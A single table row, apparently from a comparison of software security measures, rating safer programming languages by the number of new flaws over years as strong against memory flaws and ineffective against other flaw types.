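| Safer programming languages | Number of new flaws | Years | Strong for memory flaws, none for other types |
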